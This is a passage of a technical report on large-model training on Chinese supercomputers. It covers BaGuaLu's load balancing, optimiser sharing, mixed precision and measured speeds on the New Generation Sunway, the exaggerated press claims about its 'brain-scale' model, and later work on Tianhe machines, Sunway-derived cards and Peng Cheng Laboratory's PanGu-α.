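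DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight experts instead of one, which helps to explain the difference. This multiplies the token traffic by eight and, in the simplified calculation above, would lower the limit from 16,384 tokens per node to 2,048. GPUs are also faster than Sunway nodes, so a training run uses fewer of them and each processes more tokens per step. MoDa suited a machine with very many slow nodes and a model with large experts, but it does not suit all mixture-of-experts training.

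### SWIPE: giving every expert the same number of tokens

Uneven routing can also leave most of the machine idle while the busiest experts finish. The usual penalty in the loss balances routing gradually and only on average, so individual batches can still be uneven.

Chance alone causes some of this imbalance. If a router sent tokens at random to 96,000 experts, and each received 100 on average, the busiest would get nearly 150, and all the others would have to wait for it. The relative gap shrinks as the number of tokens per expert grows, but real routers favor some experts over others, especially early in training.

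SWIPE, BaGuaLu's load-balancing method, directly changes which tokens go to which experts. The router first picks an expert for each token as usual. Each expert keeps at most an equal share of the tokens, and SWIPE moves the rest to experts that still have room.

With 16 tokens and four experts, the equal share is four tokens each. Suppose the router prefers expert B:

| Expert | Router's choice | Change by SWIPE | Tokens processed |
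|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +2 | 4 |
| B | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| C | 3 | +1 | 4 |
| D | 1 | +3 | 4 |

Before the change, the layer takes as long as expert B needs to process ten tokens. Afterwards it takes as long as an expert needs to process four, so the experts' part of the work finishes 2.5 times as fast. Equal shares also make memory use predictable. NVIDIA notes that uneven routing can cause sudden peaks in memory use, which are a serious risk when the weights already fill much of a node.

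The drawback is that six of the 16 tokens go to an expert that the router did not choose. This may do little harm early in training, when the experts are still similar. Once they have specialised, it could make the model worse, unless the router has learnt by then to spread tokens evenly enough that SWIPE rarely has to move them. A speed test cannot show whether the model gets worse, because the hardware does the same amount of arithmetic whichever expert a token reaches.

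### ParO: sharing the optimiser update

Nodes with copies of the same weights would normally each store the full optimiser state, which takes 12 of the usual 16 bytes per parameter, and use it to calculate the same new weights.

ParO, BaGuaLu's optimiser, removes this duplication by splitting the update among the nodes. The idea is close to ZeRO, the memory-saving method by Rajbhandari and colleagues, and it fits neatly into an All-Reduce:

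1. In the first half of the exchange, the nodes add up their gradients so that each ends up with the total for one slice of the weights.
2. Each node updates only its own slice, and stores optimiser state only for that slice.
3. In the second half, the nodes send each other the new weights instead of the summed gradients.

If the weights and gradients use the same number format, this takes no more communication than an ordinary All-Reduce. Since MoDa keeps the copies of an expert inside one supernode, the exchange also runs on the fast links.

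The savings are large when there are many copies. With 256 copies, the memory for weights, gradients and optimiser state falls from 16 bytes per parameter to just over four. For the 1.07 billion parameters per node in the earlier example, that is 4.3 GB instead of 17 GB.

The update also becomes faster, which matters on a processor with slow memory because Adam reads and writes about 28 bytes for each parameter and does very little arithmetic on them. In the same example, the full update would take each node about 0.13 seconds at 240 GB per second, compared with about 0.48 seconds for the arithmetic of the expert layers at the 16-bit peak. Splitting the update 256 ways reduces the 0.13 seconds to half a millisecond.

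ParO helps less as models grow, because a larger model leaves room for fewer copies of each expert. If an expert exists only once, its node has to store all of that expert's optimiser state and do the whole update.

### A number format for each layer

The SW26010-Pro is almost four times as fast in 16-bit mode as in FP32, so the team had good reason to use 16 bits wherever possible. GPU developers can usually rely on ready-made recipes for mixing the two precisions. One kind keeps the weights in FP32 and converts numbers to 16 bits just before operations considered safe at that precision. Another keeps nearly the whole model in 16 bits, with an FP32 copy of the weights for the optimiser. Both typically multiply the loss by a large factor before the backward pass so that small gradients do not round to zero in FP16.

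These standard recipes failed on the New Generation Sunway. One likely reason is that they were developed for Nvidia's matrix units, which multiply 16-bit numbers but can add up the products in FP32. The Sunway chip may do the additions in 16 bits too, since its 64 operations per core per cycle match the rate of a 512-bit vector unit working entirely in 16 bits.

Adding in 16 bits can cause large errors in long sums. FP16 cannot represent 2,049, so a running total of 2,048 stays the same no matter how many times the program adds 1. Each output of a layer with *h* = 4,096 is a sum of at least 4,096 products. BF16 keeps fewer significant digits than FP16, which makes the problem worse.

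The BaGuaLu team therefore chose the precision layer by layer, using 16 bits for layers that could tolerate it and FP32 for the rest. Some layers need more precision because they add up many more values or magnify small errors. In a router, for example, a tiny change in the scores can send a token to a different expert. For this reason, NVIDIA's software has an option to run the router in FP32 when a model has many experts. It also keeps sensitive parts of a model in higher precision when the rest uses 8 or 4 bits.

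The mixed scheme was 92% faster than training entirely in FP32, about half the speedup that the peak speeds would suggest. This result would be expected if 64% of the FP32 running time became four times as fast and the rest stayed the same. Layers that remain in FP32 do not speed up, and the time spent waiting for messages to start does not shrink. Operations limited by memory can at most double in speed, since they still move half as many bytes.

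According to Semiconductor Engineering, the same machine later reached over 85% of its mixed-precision peak on HPL-MxP, which consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. The 16-bit hardware itself was therefore not the limit. Training a mixture-of-experts model involves many smaller and less regular operations.

### PyTorch above, custom code below

BaGuaLu has a PyTorch front end, so researchers can describe a model in a framework they already know. This was an advance over the Caffe-based work on TaihuLight.

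Almost everything beneath the front end was new. Operators are the basic steps of a model, such as matrix multiplication or normalisation. PyTorch calls Nvidia's ready-made code for many of them when it runs on a GPU. For the Sunway processor, the team wrote about 60,000 lines of custom operator code. This code had to divide each operation among the 384 computing cores, move data in and out of their 256 KB local memories and handle the different number formats.

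The larger local memories made this somewhat easier than on TaihuLight. Programmers can also set aside 32 KB or 128 KB of each one as a cache, so code that reads memory in regular patterns can run reasonably well without manual copying. The most demanding operators still need careful tuning.

The team also wrote a data loader to supply training text to all the nodes. Reading data had been a bottleneck on TaihuLight at only about a thousand nodes, and BaGuaLu used almost a hundred times as many. According to *New Sunway*, the New Generation Sunway has a second network for file traffic, so reading the training data does not compete with All-to-All and All-Reduce traffic.

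The PyTorch front end makes a model's description portable, but not its performance. The custom code covers only the operators that the team has already written, so a new type of layer may need new Sunway code before it runs at a useful speed. Much of the existing code would need rewriting for a processor with a different arrangement of cores and memory.

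## What BaGuaLu measured and what it did not show

BaGuaLu measured the mixed-precision speed of models of three sizes on 96,000 nodes. The 16-bit peak of those nodes is 96,000 × 55.3 TFLOPS, or 5.31 EFLOPS. The last two columns of the table give per-node figures, calculated as if each model's parameters were divided evenly among the nodes and each parameter were stored only once, at the usual 16 bytes.

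| Model | Sustained speed | Utilisation | Parameters per node | Memory per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.93 trillion parameters | 1.180 EFLOPS | 22% | 20 million | 0.3 GB |
| 14.5 trillion | 1.002 EFLOPS | 19% | 151 million | 2.4 GB |
| 174 trillion | 0.230 EFLOPS | 4% | 1.8 billion | 29 GB |

The two smaller models did well against the machine's 16-bit peak, given the work that training involves. The machine reaches under 0.4% of its peak on HPCG, which is limited by data movement, and over 85% on HPL-MxP, which is mostly large matrix multiplications. Training combines both kinds of work. The 16-bit peak is also a hard standard to meet because some of BaGuaLu's layers ran in FP32.

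The 96,000 nodes have an FP32 peak of 1.35 EFLOPS, based on the BaGuaLu paper's figure for the processor. If the 92% speedup from mixed precision applies to the two smaller models, they would run at about 0.61 and 0.52 EFLOPS in FP32, or 46% and 39% of the peak. By this estimate, switching to 16 bits nearly doubled the speed but halved utilisation. With the higher published peak of 27.6 TFLOPS per node, the FP32 shares would be about half as large.

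### What the hardware counters count

The team measured speed with hardware counters, circuits in the processor that count the operations it carries out, so they didn't have to estimate the work from the model's size. But the counters include every floating-point operation, whether or not the model needed it. If a program recomputes activations to save memory, the repeated work is counted too, so the measured FLOPS can go up while training gets slower.

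Many developers now quote model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) instead, which leaves out such repeated work. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports MFU for a successor system that the same Tsinghua group built for GPUs. In one test, a model with 423 billion parameters ran on 512 GPUs at an MFU of 30.0% when the software recomputed only selected operations, and at 24.6% when it recomputed whole layers. Utilisation measured with hardware counters would have differed much less between the two runs.

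If BaGuaLu recomputed all of its layers, its processors did about eight operations for every six that the model needed. The 22% would then correspond to an MFU of about 17%.

### 174 trillion parameters in three layers

Nearly all the weights of a large mixture-of-experts model are in its experts, so the parameter count is roughly the number of layers times the experts per layer times the weights per expert. An expert made of two matrices has 2 × *h* × *f* weights, where *h* is the width of the layer and *f* is the width inside the expert.

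The 174-trillion-parameter model has only three layers. If each node holds one expert per layer, there are 3 × 96,000 = 288,000 experts, and each has about 604 million weights. Several combinations of widths give that size, such as *h* = 4,096 and *f* = 73,728.

If each token uses one expert per layer, it passes through three of the 288,000 experts, and those three have 1.8 billion weights in total. Every token also uses the attention weights, which let the model relate tokens to one another. In the example, there are 4*h*² of these per layer, or 0.2 billion across the three layers. Each token therefore uses about 2 billion parameters, or one in every 87,000.

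The BaGuaLu model therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as a dense model with 2 billion parameters. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token. Kimi K2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model that Zhai and colleagues include in a comparison, has 1.04 trillion parameters and activates 32.6 billion of them. It does about 16 times as much arithmetic per token as the BaGuaLu model, with less than one percent of the parameters.

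With so few active parameters, each token requires little computation. By the factor-of-6 rule, 230 PFLOPS is enough for up to 19 million tokens per second, and at that rate a trillion tokens would take less than 15 hours. But even with perfectly even routing, each expert would see only about 10 million of those tokens, roughly the text of eighty novels, and would have to learn 604 million weights from them, so a developer with a trillion tokens of text would have little reason to choose this design.

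Training a model with trillions of parameters did not require a supercomputer. Alibaba's researchers trained a 10-trillion-parameter model on 512 GPUs in ten days by keeping parameters in the host computers' main memory.

### Why the largest model was slow

Each node averaged 2.4 TFLOPS on the largest model and 12.3 TFLOPS on the smallest. The estimates below, which use the layout above with one expert per node in each layer, suggest where the time could have been spent, but they are not the team's own timings.

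The volume of token traffic was probably not the main problem. An expert with 604 million weights can have a layer width of at most about 17,000, unless its inner layer is narrower than its input and output. Even at that width, the four exchanges per token per layer would take about 0.03 milliseconds at the bandwidth between supernodes, while each node spent about 1.5 milliseconds per token per layer at the measured speed.

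Other costs hardly depend on how many tokens a node processes, so they weigh most heavily when the model is large and the batch is small:

- **Reading the weights.** In the forward pass, a 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token. An expert that receives 100 tokens thus does 100 operations per byte of weights, while the processor needs 180 to stay busy.
- **Updating the weights.** Adam reads and writes about 28 bytes for each of the 1.8 billion parameters on a node, which takes 0.21 seconds at 240 GB per second. The experts' arithmetic for 1,000 tokens would take about 0.20 seconds at peak speed. ParO cannot split this work, because each expert exists only once.
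- **Starting messages.** If a node sends 1,000 tokens to 96,000 possible destinations, nearly every token travels in a message of its own, with its own start-up delay.

In the 14.5-trillion-parameter model, a node has a twelfth as many parameters, and the full update would take less than 0.02 seconds even without ParO.

Larger batches would spread these overheads over more tokens. But 1,000 tokens per node already make a batch of 96 million tokens, about 30 times the largest batch OpenAI used for GPT-3. Even larger batches would need more memory for activations and allow fewer weight updates for a given amount of text.

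In his 2023 talk, as reported by 谢 and 张, Zheng Weimin similarly saw limits in the machine's computing, network and storage hardware. He also saw a software problem, because irregular programs load the nodes unevenly and are hard to scale. He credited the improvements in memory access with a 5.3-fold gain in performance, far less than the thousandfold gain in load bandwidth.

### A training run of 500 iterations

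The speed measurements required only enough training steps to get a stable reading. To check that a model was learning, the team trained the 1.93-trillion-parameter version for 500 iterations (one weight update each). The run used half the machine "due to budgetary concerns". The loss fell to 3.46 on data from M6, Alibaba's project for training models on Chinese text and images.

If this is the usual loss for language models, a value of 3.46 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens, which is far better than guessing from a vocabulary of many thousands. This is good evidence that the new operators computed usable gradients and that the mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit layers was stable at the start of training, neither of which was certain with about 60,000 lines of custom code.

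But 500 iterations are only the beginning of a training run. Large language models typically take tens or hundreds of thousands of updates to train, and developers often spend the first several hundred or few thousand gradually increasing the updates to full size. Some numerical problems appear only much later. The run was also too short to show whether SWIPE's rerouting of tokens harms a model later in training.

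A long run would also have tested the machine's reliability, because keeping 96,000 nodes working together for weeks is much harder than running 500 iterations on half of them. When a node fails, training has to restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and optimiser state. For the 174-trillion-parameter model, the optimiser state alone would take up about 2.1 petabytes. Zheng explained in his talk that writing checkpoints at full speed requires enough processes, spread evenly over the supernodes.

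The team did not fully train any of the three models, and it published no test results on language or image tasks. There is therefore no way to tell whether the 1.93-trillion-parameter model was better than a much smaller one would have been after the same training. The team also did not release the weights for others to test. The project page by Ma and Zhai, *BaGuaLu*, has a summary of the work but no code.

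### The "brain-scale" model in the press

The researchers described the largest model in different ways. Ma and Zhai write in their summary that BaGuaLu "can train" models with 14.5 trillion parameters and "has the capability to train" models with 174 trillion. In the Chinese abstract of their companion article, *高效训练百万亿参数预训练模型的系统挑战和对策*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues (2022) write that they trained a 174-trillion-parameter model, but the English abstract has "proposed" instead of "trained". Zheng said in his talk that the system could support training tasks of that size. Since the team measured a speed of 230 PFLOPS, it must have run at least a few steps, and the model was "trained" only in that sense.

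Newspapers covered the work in June 2022, two months after the conference. The South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer achieves global first with ‘brain-scale’ AI model* described the model as "as sophisticated as a human brain" and suggested uses such as self-driving cars and facial recognition. A member of the team confirmed the presentation to the newspaper but asked not to be named because the matter was sensitive. In The Independent, Cuthbertson's *China achieves ‘brain-scale’ AI with latest supercomputer* (2022) repeated the brain comparison and partly confused the new machine with TaihuLight. It also quoted a researcher who compared the machine's parallel computing to "eating while watching television".

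The Decoder's *Artificial Intelligence* gave a more careful account, reporting that the team had trained the 1.93-trillion-parameter model in an initial test and had shown only that the software could handle the larger ones. It explained that "brain-scale" simply meant more than 100 trillion parameters.

That definition is based on the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Estimates for the human brain range from about 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, so the model is at best near the lower end. A parameter and a synapse both affect how strongly one unit influences another, but they have little else in common. Having as many parameters as a brain has synapses is not evidence of equal ability, especially for a model that had barely begun training.

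The reports also confused different measures of the machine's speed. South China Morning Post put it on a par with Frontier, the American supercomputer that then led the TOP500 list. Frontier had reached 1.102 EFLOPS in FP64, while BaGuaLu reached 1.180 EFLOPS with much of the arithmetic in 16 bits, so the two figures are not comparable. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* took the difference between two published speeds, 5.3 and 4.4 EFLOPS, as a sign that the figures were unreliable. The speeds differ because the first is the 16-bit peak of 96,000 nodes, and the second is what the earlier quantum-circuit simulation sustained in mixed precision on 107,520 nodes.

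Forecasters also had to decide what counts as training. Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* The question resolved as "yes" on 28 March 2022, probably because of BaGuaLu, which was presented about a week later. Metaculus later opened a narrower question, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), which excludes mixture-of-experts models because they can reach that size with less computation than dense models.

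Model size mattered to the institutions behind BaGuaLu. The team included researchers from Tsinghua, Alibaba, Zhejiang Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which had announced WuDao 2.0. Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI with a model of 1.75 trillion*, quotes BAAI's Huang Tiejun as saying that only "the biggest, best performing few" models would reach the market. In Du's view, record parameter counts also helped laboratories attract attention and hire staff.

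The Decoder expected that researchers might soon use BaGuaLu to train the first models with more than 100 trillion parameters. Ma and Zhai present it as a more modest effort to close the gaps between AI software and machines built for scientific computing by designing the two together. The Tsinghua group's 2026 successor, BaGuaLu-2, trains a model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs, at a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 35%.

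## AI work at the Sunway and Tianhe centres since 2022

The Tsinghua group behind BaGuaLu switched to GPUs, but other researchers kept adapting AI software to the New Generation Sunway. They worked on much smaller language models and on neural networks for physics, chemistry and weather. A group at Beihang University did similar work for the Tianhe supercomputers and published detailed measurements of training speed.

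### Smaller language models on Sunway

A language model's attention step normally produces a table with a score for every pair of tokens. For a text of 16,384 tokens, one table has 268 million scores and takes over 500 MB in a 16-bit format, and each layer produces dozens of them. FlashAttention, a method developed for GPUs, works through the table in small blocks that fit into fast local memory and never stores the whole table. *SWattention* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to the SW26010-Pro, where slow main memory makes it especially useful. The adapted code was about 2.5 times as fast as standard attention in mixed precision and twice as fast in FP32. It made training a whole GPT-style model up to 1.26 times as fast.

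BaGuaLu let the six core groups of a node share their memory, but most later tuning of AI code for this processor assumed that each group works alone. The flame simulation in *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) also ran each group separately. *SwFormer*, a 2025 framework, improves the shared-memory approach. It splits each operation into small pieces, using measurements made in advance to find the fastest split, and spreads the pieces over all six core groups. This trained GPT-3-type models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters up to 1.27 times as fast as earlier shared-memory code. Reordering the pieces brought a further gain.

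These models have less than a ten-thousandth as many parameters as BaGuaLu's largest model, but they use every parameter for each token. The 13-billion-parameter model therefore needs over six times as much arithmetic per token as the 174-trillion-parameter one. The speedups are relative to older Sunway code, so they don't show how Sunway compares with a GPU.

Few outsiders can write code for Sunway's processors. *CodegenBench* (2026), which tests how well language models write efficient programs for different processors, includes 20 tasks for TaihuLight's SW26010. According to the paper, public documentation and training data on Sunway's own instruction sets are scarce.

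### Neural networks inside simulations

Some of the largest AI runs on the New Generation Sunway were for tasks unrelated to language. *$2^{1296}$ Exponentially Complex Quantum Many-Body Simulation via Scalable Deep Learning Method* (2022) uses a neural network to simulate quantum systems with too many possible configurations to list. A system of 1,296 particles with two states each, for example, has 2^1296 configurations. The network takes one configuration and calculates how much it contributes to the overall quantum state. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the system's energy. The network also generates the sample configurations used in training, so the researchers need no data set.

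*PWDFT-SW* (2024) reports that an AI framework for quantum many-body problems scaled to 40 million Sunway cores. At 390 cores per processor, that is about 102,600 nodes, more than BaGuaLu used. In *NNQS-Transformer* (2023), Wu, Guo and colleagues applied the same approach to molecules, using a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Compiler developers later brought this method to the New Generation Sunway.

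A weather and climate model with one-kilometre grid spacing ran in mixed precision on 34 million cores, or about 87,000 nodes. *An AI-Enhanced 1km-Resolution Seamless Global Weather and Climate Model* reports that the model captured important features of the extreme rainfall over northern China in July 2023. Neural networks handle only part of the model's physics, and conventional simulation code does the rest.

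*Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that ran on both the Sunway and Tianhe lines. The program predicts how the steel of a nuclear reactor vessel ages, using a neural network to choose which atoms move next. It ran 7.7 times as fast on 16,384 nodes of the New Generation Sunway as on 2,048, and 29.4 times as fast on 8,192 nodes of Tianhe-3 as on 256. It used a mix of FP32 and FP16 on both machines. The team reached the sustained speed it highlights, 80 PFLOPS, on a third Chinese machine, ORISE, which has GPU-like accelerators.

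The program scaled almost perfectly, but this is little evidence of how well training would scale. The program divides the steel into blocks that never exchange data, whereas processors training one model have to combine their gradients at every step. Han and colleagues had also trained the network beforehand, on single Nvidia A100 GPUs.

### The Tianhe processor

The newer Tianhe machines use the MT-3000, a processor with 16 general-purpose cores and four clusters of accelerator cores. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (Lu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes its layout, in which each cluster has 24 control cores and each control core directs 16 accelerator cores. As on TaihuLight, programmers have to move data explicitly between main memory and small local memories. The whole processor reads main memory at about 120 GB per second, less than half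 the rate of the SW26010-Pro.

Han and colleagues report that Tianhe-3 has more than 110,000 nodes, each with one MT-3000 processor, and an FP64 peak of 1.6 EFLOPS. These figures don't quite agree, since 110,000 processors at the 11.5 TFLOPS they give for each would total 1.27 EFLOPS. The machine's location is also unclear. In December 2023 the Guangzhou centre unveiled Tianhe Xingyi, which some accounts identify as Tianhe-3, while Lu and Luan's team refers to the "Tianhe New-Generation" supercomputer.

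*LifeTrain*, the training paper by Lu and colleagues, gives a 16-bit peak of 8.1 TFLOPS per cluster, but its timings for matrix multiplication show that it counts a multiplication and the addition that follows as one operation. The usual convention, which the factor-of-6 rule also follows, counts them as two, making the peak 16.2 TFLOPS per cluster, or about 65 TFLOPS per processor, slightly more than the SW26010-Pro's. A cluster must therefore do about 540 operations per byte to stay busy, not 270, and utilisation in training was half what the 8.1 figure suggests.

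Lu and colleagues report that Tianhe processors ran a trained Llama model with 7 billion parameters at 67% to 84% higher throughput than an A800, the version of Nvidia's A100 for the Chinese market. But they matched the hardware by peak speed, so they were comparing several Tianhe processors with one GPU. If they used the 8.1 figure to do this, the Tianhe processors had twice as much arithmetic power as the team assumed.

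### Training speed on Tianhe

*LifeTrain* reports measurements for four sizes of dense model. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the factor-of-6 rule, the corrected peak and the measured speeds.

| Model | Clusters | Tokens per second | Utilisation | Time for a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 1,024 | 112,791 | 29% | 103 days |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 256 | 12,191 | 23% | 2.6 years |
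| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 256 | 5,268 | 24% | 6 years |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 96 | 233 | 6% | 136 years |

A utilisation of 23% to 29% is decent for a processor with such slow memory. The team achieved it mainly by using pipeline parallelism to reduce traffic on the links between clusters. Each cluster or group of clusters holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next. The common alternative, tensor parallelism, divides each matrix among several processors, which must then exchange data within every layer. On the MT-3000, a setup with tensor parallelism took about 1.2 times as long.

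The other problem was that storing all the activations used up the memory in the 13- and 32-billion-parameter tests, so the clusters had to recompute most of them. Lu and colleagues moved the recomputation out of the backward pass and into earlier gaps in the schedule. Without this change, each step took about 1.36 times as long.

The 70-billion-parameter model performed so poorly because the test used the smallest number of clusters that could hold it. The pipeline had 48 stages, but each copy of the model processed only 16 small batches per step. All 16 take 63 time slots to pass through the pipeline, and each stage works in only 16 of those slots, so it is idle three quarters of the time. That alone would reduce a utilisation of 25% to about 6%. More small batches per step would help, but this test was only meant to show that the model fits.

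For comparison, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on eight A800s with three standard software packages. The fastest package reached 25,702 tokens per second, while 256 Tianhe clusters, which make up 64 MT-3000 processors, reached 29,070. One A800 therefore processed tokens about as fast as seven MT-3000s. Lu and colleagues present the GPU figures as a reference, not a strict comparison, and the GPU runs may not have been fully optimised.

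Tianhe-3 compensates for slow processors by using many of them. The largest test used 1,024 clusters on 256 processors, about 0.2% of the machine. Throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of clusters between 256 and 1,024, but the team scaled up by adding copies of the model and enlarging the batch, which reached nearly 17 million tokens. Scaling to the full machine in the same way would require batches of about 7 billion tokens, so a trillion tokens would allow only about 140 weight updates. To use more of the machine on one model, developers would have to divide each batch more finely, and the slow links would then limit performance much more.

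The longest training run covered 1.03 billion tokens in about 245 updates, which takes roughly ten hours at the measured speed. The loss stayed within 0.081% of the loss under a simpler schedule on the same hardware, so the rescheduling did not damage the calculation. The final loss of 1.83 is far too low for a model trained from random weights on only a billion tokens, so the run probably started from Llama 2's published weights. The run is a good check on the software, but it is not an example of training a language model from scratch.

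### From supercomputers to accelerator cards

Engineers in Wuxi have also turned the Sunway design into a card for ordinary servers. *SW-IntraCC*, by Zhao, Gu and colleagues, describes this Sunway AI accelerator card, whose processor has four groups of 32 computing cores. Their institutions include the developer of the Sunway supercomputers. The card has 60 GB of HBM and dedicated hardware for multiplying matrices, both of which the SW26010-Pro lacks.

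The card's main weakness was communication among its own core groups. In a 128-card setup for training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, communication took more than 20% of the time. One common exchange ran at 34 GB per second on a ring designed for 100, because the host computer had to start and synchronise three separate rounds. The team let each core group write its data to a shared part of the memory, where the others could read it directly. This raised the speed to 57 GB per second for 8 MB of data. They tested the method on a single card and projected that it would save 13 days in training the Llama model on 2 trillion tokens.

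A Wuxi company, Tecorigin (太初元碁), sells very similar products. *2025人工智能计算大会* (2025), from the news site Huanqiu (环球网), lists Tecorigin's T100 and T110 accelerator cards and a liquid-cooled cluster, and describes the cards' design as "heterogeneous many-core", the usual term for Sunway processors. The company's software stack is called SDAA, according to gmt8press' *The Tai Chu Yuanqi completed the Zhifu GLM-5.0 and the Ali Qianwen* (2026), and Zhao and colleagues use the same name for the Sunway card's software. The shared name, city and type of design make a common origin very likely, but they don't prove a formal tie between Tecorigin and the Wuxi supercomputing centre.

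Tecorigin's products run on its own chips. Han and colleagues used a cluster of 512 Tecorigin nodes, each with eight T111 modules and two processors from the Chinese company Loongson. They only ran their finished steel network on it. The cluster's FP16 peak is 1.31 EFLOPS, or about 320 TFLOPS per module, which is roughly equal to an A100's and almost six times an SW26010-Pro's. At 40% utilisation, the cluster could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens in under three weeks, while 128 modules would need about 19 months.

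Most published work with language models on these cards is about running the models. Tecorigin announced in February 2026 that it had adapted the large open models GLM-5.0 and Qwen3.5 to the T100. *SW-Inf* (2026) presents a method for faster inference on the Sunway card.

The company Qingcheng Jizhi also sells a training system called BaGuaLu. The name isn't enough to tell which chips the product uses, because the original BaGuaLu ran on Sunway and BaGuaLu-2 runs on GPUs.

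### The search for a widely used model

A search of arXiv and the wider web found no developer's account of training a widely used language model on Sunway or Tianhe processors. The search did not cover news archives, and a centre or company could have trained such a model without publishing the details.

The Tianjin centre announced its own Chinese language model, Tianhe Tianyuan, in 2023. The search found no technical account of it, so its size, training data and hardware remain unconfirmed. *LifeTrain*, which covers training on the same line of machines, does not mention Tianyuan and uses model designs from Meta, Alibaba and Baichuan.

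The Beihang researchers write in their 2026 paper on inference that the Tianhe system still runs mostly traditional scientific applications, such as molecular dynamics, and that deep learning makes poor use of its hardware. This also suggests that language models are not a major part of its work.

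## Peng Cheng Laboratory and the spread of state AI computing centres

The Chinese state has also paid for machines designed for AI. The early ones used Ascend accelerators from the telecoms company Huawei. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, set the example with Cloud Brain II, and Wuhan and other cities followed with smaller machines.

### Cloud Brain II

The laboratory and Huawei developed Cloud Brain II together. In September 2020 they chose a site in a Shenzhen industrial park and aimed for 1,000 PFLOPS, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020). The laboratory's director describes the hardware in the slides *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System* (Gao, 2020, with additions from 2021). The machine has 4,096 Ascend 910 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 256 TFLOPS, for a total of 1.05 EFLOPS. This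 total is about a fifth of the 16-bit peak of the 96,000 Sunway nodes that BaGuaLu used.

Each server combines eight Ascend chips with four of Huawei's Kunpeng processors. The engineers gave the network between servers twice the capacity needed for the traffic the servers could generate, so all 512 could communicate at full speed at once. The New Generation Sunway can't do this across supernodes.

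The slides include results from MLPerf, a standard set of speed tests for AI training. In June 2021, 1,024 Ascend chips trained ResNet-50 in 39 seconds, and the same number of Nvidia A100s took 35. The A100's peak arithmetic speed is 22% higher, but it was only 12% faster in the test, so the Ascend chips reached at least as large a share of their peak. ResNet-50 is a small network, so it is a weak test of how the chips would perform on large language models.

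Software was a bigger obstacle, because most researchers wrote their code for Nvidia GPUs. In 2021 the laboratory ran three development camps where programmers moved more than 70 models to MindSpore, Huawei's AI framework. By Gao's count, these made up over 60% of the converted models in MindSpore's public collection.

### PanGu-α: 207 billion parameters on 2,048 chips

The best-known model trained on the machine is PanGu-α, a Chinese language model that the laboratory developed with Huawei and Peking University. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes versions with 2.6, 13 and 207 billion parameters. The team trained the largest on 2,048 Ascend chips, half of Cloud Brain II's total.

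At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the largest version needs 3.3 TB of memory before activations, and each chip had 32 GB. The team divided the work as follows:

1. The model's 64 layers form a pipeline of 16 stages with four layers each, one stage per server.
2. The eight chips in a server use tensor parallelism within their stage, which keeps its heavy traffic on the fastest links.
3. Sixteen servers, or 128 chips, hold one complete copy of the model. Sixteen such copies each process a different part of the batch.
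4. The copies share out the optimiser state, much as in ZeRO and BaGuaLu's ParO.
5. The chips discard many activations and recompute them in the backward pass.

Each chip held about 1.6 billion parameters. With a full set of optimiser state, these would have taken up 26 GB of its 32 GB of memory. Splitting the state among the 16 copies of the model cut that to less than 8 GB and left the rest for activations.

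The copies exchange gradients over the links between racks, which are the slowest. BaGuaLu's designers did the opposite, but PanGu-α is a dense model with no experts to send tokens to, and the program can overlap much of the gradient exchange with the backward pass.

The published schedule lists 260,000 weight updates. Halfway through, the team cut the run to 1,024 chips to free the others for different experiments. The loss reached about 2.49 and was still falling when training stopped. Zeng and colleagues call their models "under-trained".

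It is unclear how much of the planned training the team completed. The training set for the largest model had 258.5 billion tokens. The team lists the number of passes it made through each type of text, from 0.41 for the e-books to 3.65 for the public data sets, and each type's share of the training mix. The two sets of figures don't agree, and imply a total of about 100 billion to more than 900 billion tokens, depending on the type of text. One full pass through the data would have given the model only 1.2 tokens per parameter, while researchers at DeepMind concluded a year later that about 20 makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

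The testing was also incomplete, because the team ran its 16 standard language tasks only on the two smaller models. The largest model predicted held-out text better than the smaller ones, with a perplexity of 15.6 against 17.7 for the 13-billion-parameter version. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.) The team also published samples of the largest model's poems, summaries and dialogue, and judged roughly 90% of its output in the best categories acceptable.

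When the PanGu-α paper appeared in April 2021, the team had released its software for splitting models and was still looking for a way to share the weights. Gao's later slides list the 13- and 200-billion-parameter versions as open, along with the code, the training text and an online service. This public record has gaps, but it is much fuller than the one for WuDao 2.0, which BAAI announced a few weeks after PanGu-α.

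### What Ascend clusters reached later

Huawei's researchers went on to train two much larger models. The first, *PanGu-Σ* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023), is a mixture of experts with 1.085 trillion parameters. The team trained it on 512 Ascend 910 chips, whose combined 16-bit peak performance is about a fortieth of what BaGuaLu had available. The weights, gradients and optimiser state would not quite have fitted into the chips' combined memory, so the team moved the optimiser state to the host computers and updated only the experts that each batch had used.

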